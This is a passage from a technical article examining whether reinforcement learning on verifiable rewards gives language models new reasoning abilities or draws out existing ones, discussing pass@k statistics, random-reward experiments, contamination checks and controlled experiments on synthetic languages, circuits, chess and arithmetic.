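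Some researchers therefore look for new abilities inside the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked patterns of internal activity and found 13 that had no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. It concludes that training built them from scratch. This evidence doesn't depend on the choice of k in pass@k, but it is limited by how much of the model's text researchers can examine. A pattern may be inactive early in training only because the model rarely writes the kind of reasoning that activates it.

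## How to test whether an ability is new

Claiming that training created an ability means claiming that the base model could not have done the same thing within a fixed budget. No single experiment can show this, because the base model might have succeeded with another prompt, another temperature or a few thousand more attempts. Each test can only rule out one ordinary explanation for a gain.

### What a run of failures proves

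The most common test gives the base model many attempts at a problem and looks for one success. The 3/n rule described earlier gives a rough upper limit on the success rate after n failures. The exact limit, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,024 failures, p is 0.29%. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 failures on that one problem.

In a large test set, some solvable problems will by chance look unsolvable, as with the questions for Databricks' search agent. If the base model solves each of 30 problems on 0.1% of attempts, it would fail to solve about 11 of them in 1,024 attempts each, then solve about seven of those 11 in another 1,024. Researchers therefore need one batch of samples to pick out the unsolved problems and a second to measure the base model on them.

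Results from the University of California, Berkeley, show how few successes a change can depend on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, maths training lowered the number of AIME 2024 problems that Qwen3-14B solved within 1,024 attempts from 27 to 25, and raised the number for AIME 2025 from 23 to 25. Four problems account for both changes:

| Problem | Correct answers before training | Correct answers after training |
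|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, placing chips on a grid | 3 of 1,024 | 0 of 1,024 |
| AIME 2024, colouring an octagon | 1 | 0 |
| AIME 2025, area of a region | 0 | 24 |
| AIME 2025, remainder from a recurrence | 0 | 1 |

If training had made no difference on the area problem, the chance that all 24 correct answers would come from the trained model would be less than 1 in 16 million. The octagon and recurrence problems provide no evidence of a difference, because a single correct answer would be equally likely to come from either model if training had no effect. Counts of correct answers for each problem are therefore much more informative than the total number of problems solved. Even on the area problem, the base model's success rate could be as high as 0.29%, compared with about 2.3% for the trained model.

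### Coverage at 1,024 attempts

The Berkeley team measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, on six tests. These are the results for Qwen3-14B before and after training on maths:

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
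| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The team also trained Qwen on a mix of maths and code, and Google's Gemma 3 on maths. Across the three trained models and three maths tests, pass@1024 fell in seven of nine comparisons. It rose on BoxNet for all three models. Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake trained ones therefore holds for most of the maths results but not for BoxNet, which the base models rarely solved.

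The choice of problems can decide the result. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would find the right letter within 16 attempts 99% of the time. The base model's perfect score at 1,024 attempts is therefore not evidence that it can do the science. MATH500 is also a poor test of new abilities, because the base model already solved nearly all of it, leaving almost no room for new successes.

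Training also changed success rates on individual problems by large amounts, in both directions. On one CodeContests problem, the base model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after training on maths and code, every program the model wrote was too slow. On another, the base model never succeeded and the trained model succeeded 74 times. Gemma made the largest gain, on a BoxNet puzzle about moving three boxes to their targets, one of them by way of a neighbouring square. It went from no successes to 749, so training raised its success rate roughly 250-fold or more. Gemma's pass@1 on BoxNet still fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, because it lost more correct answers on puzzles it could already solve than it gained on new ones.

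The Berkeley team argues that a model can gain or lose coverage by shifting probability among strategies it already has. Coverage at N attempts, or pass@N, is the share of problems the model solves at least once in N attempts, and it depends mainly on problems whose success rate is around one in N. At a success rate of one in 1,024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 63%. Tripling the rate raises that chance to 95%, and cutting the rate to a tenth lowers it to 9.5%. A rise in pass@1024 could therefore come from the model using a very rare strategy slightly more often. That explanation is less convincing for the BoxNet puzzle, where the change was much larger.

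All of these figures apply to one set of sampling settings. The team used a temperature of 0.7, limited answers to 16,384 tokens and excluded the least likely tokens at each step. A correct solution that needs an excluded token could never appear, however many samples the team drew. A length limit can also make a model fail a problem it would have solved with more tokens. The best temperature for one attempt differs from the best for many, so a fair test should tune the settings separately for each model, using problems outside the test.

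### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can sometimes guess correctly, especially if it can narrow the range or spot a likely number. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-pass@k, after "chain of thought", a common name for the written reasoning, and calculate it with the usual estimator for pass@k. If a model gives the right answer in 40 of 1,024 attempts, but only two of those 40 contain correct reasoning, its pass@64 is about 93% and its CoT-pass@64 is about 12%.

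Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained with DAPO. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in earlier work. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH500 and the competition set AMC 2023, and training did not improve results on Minerva. Minerva contains many physics problems with free-form answers, whereas the training problems all had whole-number answers.

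They also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and a fifth of attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.26. GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36, so it favours sound reasoning even though the reasoning itself isn't graded. This holds only if sound reasoning succeeds more often on the given problem. A shortcut that reliably produces the right answer earns just as much reward. In their own training run, many correct answers to the easier training problems still had flawed reasoning after accuracy neared 100%.

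The method's weak point is the judge. Hundreds of thousands of solutions were too many to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, most, or all of its checks passed. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves. Even small error rates matter at large k. If a base model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 50 times, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of flawed solutions, the judge has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of them. Repeated checks help less if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

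The judge can also be too strict. The definition requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a short solution with the right idea may fail because it skips steps. Some of the trained model's lead could therefore come from learning to write out its steps. A program that checks each step can avoid these errors, but only on tasks designed for it.

CoT-pass@k is good at removing lucky guesses, but it can't establish how the model found its answer, because even correct written reasoning may have had little to do with that answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and checked whether its preferred answer changed. Reasoning training made the answer less dependent on the written reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little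 after training, training the model to answer directly produced similar accuracy.

### New routes to a solution

Another test is to look for solution methods that the base model never used. For each of 240 questions in maths, science and programming, the Berkeley team collected 16 responses from Qwen3-14B and 16 from its maths-trained version. A language model described the main strategy in each response. It then grouped the descriptions into "routes" without seeing which model had written which response, and a second language model checked the results. Two routes counted as different if they represented the problem differently or relied on a different main idea, such as algebra rather than a search through all possibilities.

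The trained model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, fewer than the base model's 3.24. But 12.7% of its responses followed a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, a much faster method.

Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model lacked these routes. By the formula above, a route missing from 16 responses could still account for 17% of the base model's output. Suppose a model takes one route 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. A sample of 16 responses would show 3.24 routes on average, the same as the real base model. But in a second sample from the same model, nearly 9% of responses would follow a route missing from the first. The real distribution is unknown, so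 we can't conclude that chance produced 9 of the 12.7 points. To measure the effect of chance, the comparison needs a second set of base responses as a control.

The binary-search example is still good evidence that training changed how often the model used a method. Several hundred more responses from the base model would help show whether it could use that method at all. Researchers would also have to check that the method leads to correct solutions, because the classification included incorrect and unfinished ones.

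### Getting the same gain cheaply

If an intervention that teaches the model almost nothing produces the same gain as reasoning training, the ability was probably there already. The simplest such intervention is to test the base model properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported base scores well below those in official or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the correctly tested base model. Better prompts, a few worked examples, the recommended temperature, a longer token limit and a better program for extracting answers could account for the differences in base scores.

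*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Karan and Du gained as much on the same model and test by lowering the temperature. A 20-point gain from training that model is therefore hard to interpret.

Worked examples need more care because they can also teach a method. If a prompt shows the base model how to solve the type of problem being tested, the model's success is weak evidence that it could do so before. Examples of easier problems, chosen to show the expected layout and level of detail, make a better control.

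Light fine-tuning serves the same purpose when prompting is not enough. Researchers can train the base model briefly on solutions to easy problems, so that it learns to finish its answers and put them in the right place. Some researchers also see evidence of elicitation in how small the useful part of a training update can be. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained models on Countdown with GRPO. Every ten steps, they kept only the largest component of the change to the parameters. Test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. This is weaker evidence than a successful prompt, because a simple change to the parameters can have complicated effects on behaviour and the model still received correct rewards throughout training.

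Training on one problem is a stronger test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. The best-studied problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model was already highly likely to reach the final step, a cube root, and more than half of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. Training instead rewarded the reference answer of 12.8, which is less accurate.

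A model can't learn geometry or number theory from one sail problem, but this one improved in every branch of maths on the test. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better answer formatting, as they do for training on the full set. The rest must come from changes in how the model uses what it knows. They also found that a term encouraging varied output raised the score by 27 points without any reward for correctness.

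Training on one problem was less effective for a model without special maths pretraining. The ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem and to 57.2% with the full set. One problem therefore produced about three quarters of the gain, and the remaining 14 points required more data. A search for new abilities should begin with those 14 points, although more varied problems might also draw out more old abilities.

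### Rewards decided by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers that the model often gave raised the score by 24.1 points. The random rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so most of the model's usual gain on MATH500 did not depend on that information.

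The same treatment did little or nothing for Llama models and for OLMo 2, a fully open model family, and sometimes lowered their scores. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and worked out the output itself, since it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, so it explains perhaps half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also mention less repetition as another behavior that training may have encouraged.

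The researchers tested the explanation by making models begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Most of the models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family got worse, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had not written code before, rose from 3.0% to 13.0%. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code at first, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. The later decline in code suggests that correct rewards do something that random ones do not.

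It is less clear why random rewards should favour any habit, since their advantages average zero for every kind of answer and so should not push the model in any particular direction. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, the rule that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token at 1% must stop at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already does most. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

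*Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists two competing explanations, memorised test questions and the general strength of the starting model, and concludes that the question is open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and that the model can learn little from the rewards themselves.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to test for dormant ability. They compared two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and a later one that had also seen 5 billion tokens of selected, task-focused text. They trained each version 16 times, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. With answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average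 and the later one 13.7. Because both versions trained on the same answers and rewards, the difference must lie in the models.

The prompt also mattered. When the team replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a later version of the model still improved its score from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the team replaced the instruction with random tokens too, the score never went above 23%.

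Judging random rewards by their best runs exaggerates what they can do. Mao and colleagues had to check answers to identify a run that reached 68.5%, and that checking brings back the information that the random rewards had left out. Their formal definition of what a model can reach uses the average over runs, and the averages they report are much lower than the best results. Anyone using this test should run it many times and report the average.

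Consistent improvement from training with random rewards is good evidence that a model already had an ability, but a lack of improvement shows very little. Some versions of OLMo 2 improved with correct rewards and hardly at all with random ones, but they may have needed correct rewards to bring out an ability they already had. A low starting score is also weak evidence that an ability is absent. Two versions that both started at 3.5% on arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards.

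### Questions the model has seen before

A model that memorised test questions in pretraining may only need to learn to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each question and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of MATH500 problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%, without having seen the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model reproduced any of the questions. Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions and none from AIME 2025.

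The check can miss contamination, since a model may have memorized a solution without being able to reproduce the question. It can also wrongly suggest contamination when the ending of a question is easy to predict, so the comparison with another model and a newer test is useful.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the pretraining data and repeated the reward experiment. Correct rewards steadily raised performance beyond the base model's measured limit. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. The researchers conclude that memorised questions explain Qwen's gains from random rewards on MATH500.

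That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Long arithmetic differs from competition maths in more ways than being new to the model, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall of answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem with a different story, so it may have memorised types of problem as well as particular ones. Mao and colleagues also found some gains from random rewards on generated problems. Contamination is probably one cause among several. On AIME 2025, which none of the models could have seen, the weak and random rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

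### Changed problems

Transfer tests measure whether a gain persists when the problems change. New problems of the same kind test for memorised answers. Larger versions, with more steps or objects, test whether the model has a general method. Problems that put the same calculation inside a different story test whether the method depends on familiar wording.

A model can pass all of these tests using an ability it already had. In the experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, training on a single maths problem raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%. The Berkeley team's maths training raised Qwen3-14B's score on CoQA, a test of reading a passage and answering questions about it, from 11.8% to 53.6%. Maths problems are very unlikely to have taught the model to read, and it more likely learned to answer in a form the test accepts. Transfer therefore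 shows that a gain is general, but to show that the ability is new, researchers also have to give the base model the changed problems, with the same budget and the same simple help.

Failure to transfer can mislead in a similar way. The same maths-trained model's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on a test of using software tools. In one case, the model chose the right tool and made the correct request, but the scoring program marked its answer wrong because it then invented further steps.

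### The tests in order

It makes sense to run the simplest tests first, because they often leave a smaller gain to explain with the more demanding ones. Suppose a company trains a model on scheduling puzzles, where the goal is to find the shortest time in which a set of machines can finish a list of jobs. On 200 public puzzles, with one attempt at each, the trained model solves 62% and the base model solves 8%. The company announces that the model has a new ability, and outside researchers test the claim.

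1. They fix the budget before looking at any results: 1,024 attempts per puzzle, 16,000 tokens per attempt and no tools.
2. They tune the prompt, temperature and answer format for each model on 50 spare puzzles. The base model now scores 21% on the public set and the trained model 63%, so the gain falls from 54 points to 42.
3. They show the base model the first 60% of each public puzzle, and it completes 30 of the 200 word for word. They replace the whole set with 200 newly generated puzzles. The scores are now 14% and 55%.
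4. The answer is a small whole number that a model could guess, so they require a complete schedule, which a program can check. The scores fall to 12% and 54%.
5. They give the base model 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and it solves 160. A second batch of 1,024 attempts at the other 40 solves six more. The remaining 34 have each survived 2,048 attempts, which puts the base model's success rate on any one of them below about 0.15%. The trained model solves 26 of the 34 on at least 5% of its attempts.
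6. They try four cheap interventions on the base model: worked examples of easy puzzles, brief fine-tuning on 50 easy solutions, reinforcement learning on one puzzle, and random rewards in a run they chose in advance. Each resulting model gets 1,024 attempts per puzzle. Together they solve nine of the 26, leaving 17.
7. They write 20 variations on each of the 17 puzzles, half of them retold as hospital rotas and half with more jobs. The trained model solves 45% of the rotas and 20% of the larger puzzles in one attempt. The base model gets 64 attempts at each of the 340 variations and fails all 21,760, so its average success rate is below about 0.014%.

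Within the stated budget, the company has good evidence of a new ability on 17 of the 200 puzzles. If the trained model solves those 17 in 30% of its attempts, they contribute 17 × 0.30 / 200, or about 2.6 points, to the 42-point gain that remained after step 4. Nearly all of the other 39 points come from puzzles that the base model could already solve with enough attempts or a little help.

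## Experiments in which everything the model has seen is known

Much of the dispute about new abilities comes from not knowing what large models learned in pretraining. When a Qwen model starts using an unfamiliar method after reasoning training, outside researchers can't tell whether its pretraining data contained hundreds of examples of that method or none. If researchers instead train a small model from scratch on artificial or narrowly chosen data, they know every example it has seen. If the task has exact rules, a program can check each step of the reasoning as well as the answer. Researchers can also change one aspect of pretraining and repeat the whole process, which would be far too expensive with a large model. The drawback is that these small models can do only one kind of task.

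### A language of letter replacements

Abdulsalam and colleagues built an artificial language from 20 letters to study compressed procedures, the borderline case of a new ability discussed earlier. Each letter can be replaced by any of one to three fixed strings. No two letters share a string, so a string always contracts back to the same letter. During pretraining, a small model read random chains of these replacements, which had no goal and made one replacement per step. For example, one chain begins with "bqt", which becomes "feqt" when b expands and then "fendt" when q expands.

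For reinforcement learning, the researchers expanded a single letter several times and asked the model to reduce the result back to that letter. On level 1, the ordinary solution, which makes one replacement per step, fits within 256 tokens. On level 2 it needs one more replacement than will fit, on level 3 two more, and so on up to level 5. They trained the model only on levels 1 to 3. They rewarded the correct layout and final letter without checking whether each replacement was legal, so the model could also earn the reward with illegal steps.

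Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest levels, 4 and 5, in 1,024 attempts at each problem, which puts its average success rate there below about one in 11,000. It solved three of 16 problems on level 2 and one of 16 on level 3. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems on both level 4 and level 5 within 16 attempts, although it had trained on neither level.

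The researchers compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model writes several answers to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Both methods used the same problems and reward, with four answers per problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, especially on the easier levels, but then stalled. Reinforcement learning overtook it, and its lead was largest on the hardest levels.

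Because the rules were known, a program could classify every step the models wrote as a single legal replacement, a valid shortcut, or an illegal step. Shortcuts either combined replacements that depend on each other or made independent ones at the same time, such as turning "dffae" into "bc" when "dff" stands for b and "ae" for c. Early in reinforcement learning, successful solutions consisted mostly of single replacements. Shortcuts that combined dependent replacements became common after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single replacements after about 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had used before, so its success came more from procedures it had learned than from new lucky guesses.

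### Why imitating successes fell behind

The model trained by rejection fine-tuning also tried many shortcuts, but most of them were illegal. It was exploring plenty of new steps and failing to separate the good ones from the bad. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by considering how GRPO treats any feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose a group has G answers, of which n are correct. The feature appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. The sum of the advantages of all answers containing it is then proportional to

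k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

This is the feature's share among correct answers minus its share among wrong ones. In the earlier group with 4 correct answers out of 16, the advantage is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. An illegal shortcut that appears in 2 correct answers and 9 wrong ones has a total advantage of about −1.7, so GRPO makes it less common. A valid shortcut that appears in 3 correct and 3 wrong answers has a total of about +3.5. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the four correct answers, so it teaches the model to copy the illegal shortcut from the two that contain it.

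This calculation leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers also show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary reinforcement learning, which is consistent with rejection fine-tuning's fast start. It would also discourage illegal shortcuts under those conditions, because raising the probability of some steps lowers the probability of others. The gap must therefore depend on practical details such as the small groups of four answers and the repeated copying of whole solutions. Running rejection fine-tuning with much larger groups would help show how much of the gap remains. The same mechanism may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues gained so little from fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers in their experiment on combining functions.

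### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues then changed the pretraining data by adjusting a weight in their data generator that controlled how likely the random chains were to contract. If three expansions and one contraction are possible at some point, the generator chooses the contraction 25% of the time with a weight of 1, and 57% of the time with a weight of 4. A higher weight makes contractions more frequent and makes several in a row more likely.

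To separate these two effects, the researchers pretrained another model on data in which contractions were as frequent as with a weight of 2 but followed one another less often. During reinforcement learning, this model developed about as few shortcuts as the one pretrained with a weight of 1, while models pretrained with higher weights developed more shortcuts, and sooner. Knowing every replacement rule was not enough for a model to develop many shortcuts; it also needed to have read passages in which one contraction led to the next, even though none of those passages contained a shortcut.

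Supporters of the reliability view could say that these stretches already spelled out the full procedure and that training only shortened it. But the experiment at least identifies what the base model had to contain, which nobody could do by sampling from a large model with unknown training data.

### The same training on a pretrained model

The letters in this language have no meaning, so the model might have memorised each shortcut as a fixed string. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits by removing one gate at a time. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens and taught the model what each gate did through worked examples that contained no shortcuts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, limiting each answer to 128 tokens.

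Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solution fitted within the limit, but rarely solved those whose ordinary solution was longer, with 1,024 attempts. After it, with 16 attempts, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 that required saving two, 6 that required three and 4 that required four. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut, and none relied on an illegal step.

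The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model could not reuse a memorised string. The table shows how often the model correctly applied four shortcuts on circuits that allowed them. "Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Shortcut | Needed during training | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
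| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three rows, the bracketed expression is always true or always false, whatever Y is. The model had evidently learned to remove such expressions and could remove them in a combination it had not needed before. The fourth shortcut works for a different reason, and the model never used it. The model therefore transferred what it had learned, but only to closely related cases.

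This second experiment is less controlled than the first. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data must have included text about logic, and the meaningless gate names make that knowledge harder to use but don't remove it. The worked examples may also have taught the model to remove only one gate at a time, suppressing shortcuts it could have used before. Testing the original model on the same circuits with ordinary gate names would show whether reinforcement learning restored some of those shortcuts.

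### Chess from human games to puzzles

Chess is less artificial and lets researchers study scaling as well as individual steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The models read only moves, in a vocabulary of 81 tokens. The researchers removed every game that passed through a position used in later training or testing, so no model had seen a test position before.

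The next stage taught the models to reason by writing out chess moves. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed possible continuations, and the team wrote them one after another as a reasoning trace. A chess program chose the best continuation, which became the answer. The models learned to write such a trace before choosing a move. The team then trained them on puzzles with GRPO, rewarding them only if every move in the solution was correct.

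The team carried out 36 reinforcement learning runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from different points in pretraining. They fitted a straight line on a logarithmic axis to each run instead of an S-shaped curve, and looked for a way to predict that line from pretraining alone. The result is

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − 20)

where R is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. L is the pretraining loss on human games that the model has not seen.

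At 10²⁰ FLOP the second term is zero, so the predicted score is f(L), which rises exponentially as the loss falls. With the published constants, a model with a loss of 0.55 would score about 14%, and one with a loss of 0.50 about 24%. The other function, g, gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It depends mainly on the amount of pretraining data and less on model size. Using ten times as many pretraining tokens raises this gain by roughly 1.7 percentage points.

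More pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and makes further reinforcement learning more productive. The first relationship is tighter. Across the runs, lower pretraining loss went with higher scores at 10²⁰ FLOP, with a rank correlation of −0.99. The correlation between pretraining tokens and slope was 0.84.

The team tested the law by leaving out one run at a time, refitting the two functions and forecasting the missing run. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they supplied the run's measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they also had to predict the loss from model size and data. When they left out every run with the 680-million-parameter model, the error rose to 4.8 points. This last test is the most informative for a developer because the forecast is for a model more than three times as large as any in the fit.

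These errors are small partly because some runs barely improved. When the loss had to be predicted, the forecast for a typical run fit the data worse than a flat line at that run's average. The law is better at predicting how good a model will be than how its score will change during a run. It also worked less well on easy puzzles, where the stronger models' slopes had flattened.

Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough for the team to estimate a ceiling. The ten estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. These models were the same size and went through the same later stages, so this kind of ceiling depends on the starting model as well as on reinforcement learning.

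### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

The law can also be used to estimate the best division of a fixed compute budget without training more models. For each budget, the team compared the predicted scores of about 400 divisions at each of 13 model sizes and picked the highest. The predicted best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% at the larger budget where the 680-million-parameter model was best. In the actual runs with the 20-million-parameter model, the share that scored best rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

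The exact percentages matter less than the upward trend, because a fairly wide range of divisions gave almost the same predicted score. Ord's constant 3:1 ratio of pretraining to reasoning training, which gives reasoning training 25%, falls inside the range. The best share for reasoning training rises with the budget because pretraining has diminishing returns too. Reinforcement learning works poorly on a weak base model, but once the base model is good, further pretraining improves it only slowly.

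The results above are for pass@1. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model, quickly at first and then more gradually. For larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pretraining often improved it more than extra reinforcement learning did. A developer who cared about solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts would therefore divide the same budget differently. The pass@16 results agree with what Yue and colleagues found in language models, and here contaminated test questions can't explain them.

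Some of the pass@1 gain may have come from reinforcement learning repairing damage done by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave lower pass@1 than fine-tuning on the answers alone, so reinforcement learning began from a lower score than necessary. A setting meant to help the models handle longer texts had also not taken effect during fine-tuning, and correcting it improved the fine-tuned models, particularly the smaller ones.

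### Which moves became more likely

Because every legal move in a chess position can be listed, researchers could calculate the probability that a 50-million-parameter model would choose each one. They did this before and during reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. If training only sharpened the model's preferences, the new probabilities would be close to the old ones raised to some power, as in the sampling method of Karan and Du. The best single power after 750 training steps was 1.35, so the model became more decisive on average. But applying that power removed only 17% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and the best power varied widely between positions.

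On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely moves. On hard puzzles, two opposite changes became more common. Sometimes a correct move that started below 5% probability rose into the top three, and sometimes the correct move stayed outside the top three while the most likely wrong move became even more likely. Both changes could happen in the same position. On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. After reinforcement learning, the correct move was the most likely, but a different wrong move also had a substantial share.

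The mixture helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat, since new successes and reinforced mistakes cancel out. It is weaker evidence that training created new abilities. The team's definition of a discovery includes moves that had a 4% probability before training, but a model would choose such a move at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so it could already find them. In a long puzzle, though, three correct moves at 4% each have a combined probability of only 0.0064%. Raising all three probabilities could make a practically unsolvable puzzle solvable, but the team's categories describe single positions and don't show how often this happened.

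Reinforcement learning in these runs improved the models' reasoning traces in a limited way. The models considered more and better alternatives, and they more often chose the best move they had considered. However, they did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with longer lines of play.

### Arithmetic at the edge of competence

Changing the difficulty of the problems can produce both the flat pass@16 seen in chess and the new solutions seen in the letter language, two results that look contradictory. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) showed this with one kind of model in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic stories about animals in zoos, teachers in schools and films at festivals. Each story comes from a graph of which quantities depend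 on which, and its difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.

An attempt counted as correct only if every required step matched the graph and the final answer was right, which rules out lucky guesses. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both for that range and for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points.

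Zhang and colleagues use the term "edge of competence" for problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model usually failed but sometimes solved. When they trained only on easier problems with 7 to 10 operations, or only on harder ones with 17 to 20, the reward soon stopped rising. They conclude that the studies of Yue and Yuan do not conflict, because Yue mostly tested problems that pretraining had covered and Yuan tested problems that it had not.

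That explanation accounts for much of the disagreement over facts, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over words. At the edge of competence, training rewards the model's occasional successes, so a supporter of the reliability view could describe the gain on problems with 11 to 14 operations as elicitation. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is harder to describe that way, because those problems had more operations than any the model saw in pretraining or reinforcement learning.

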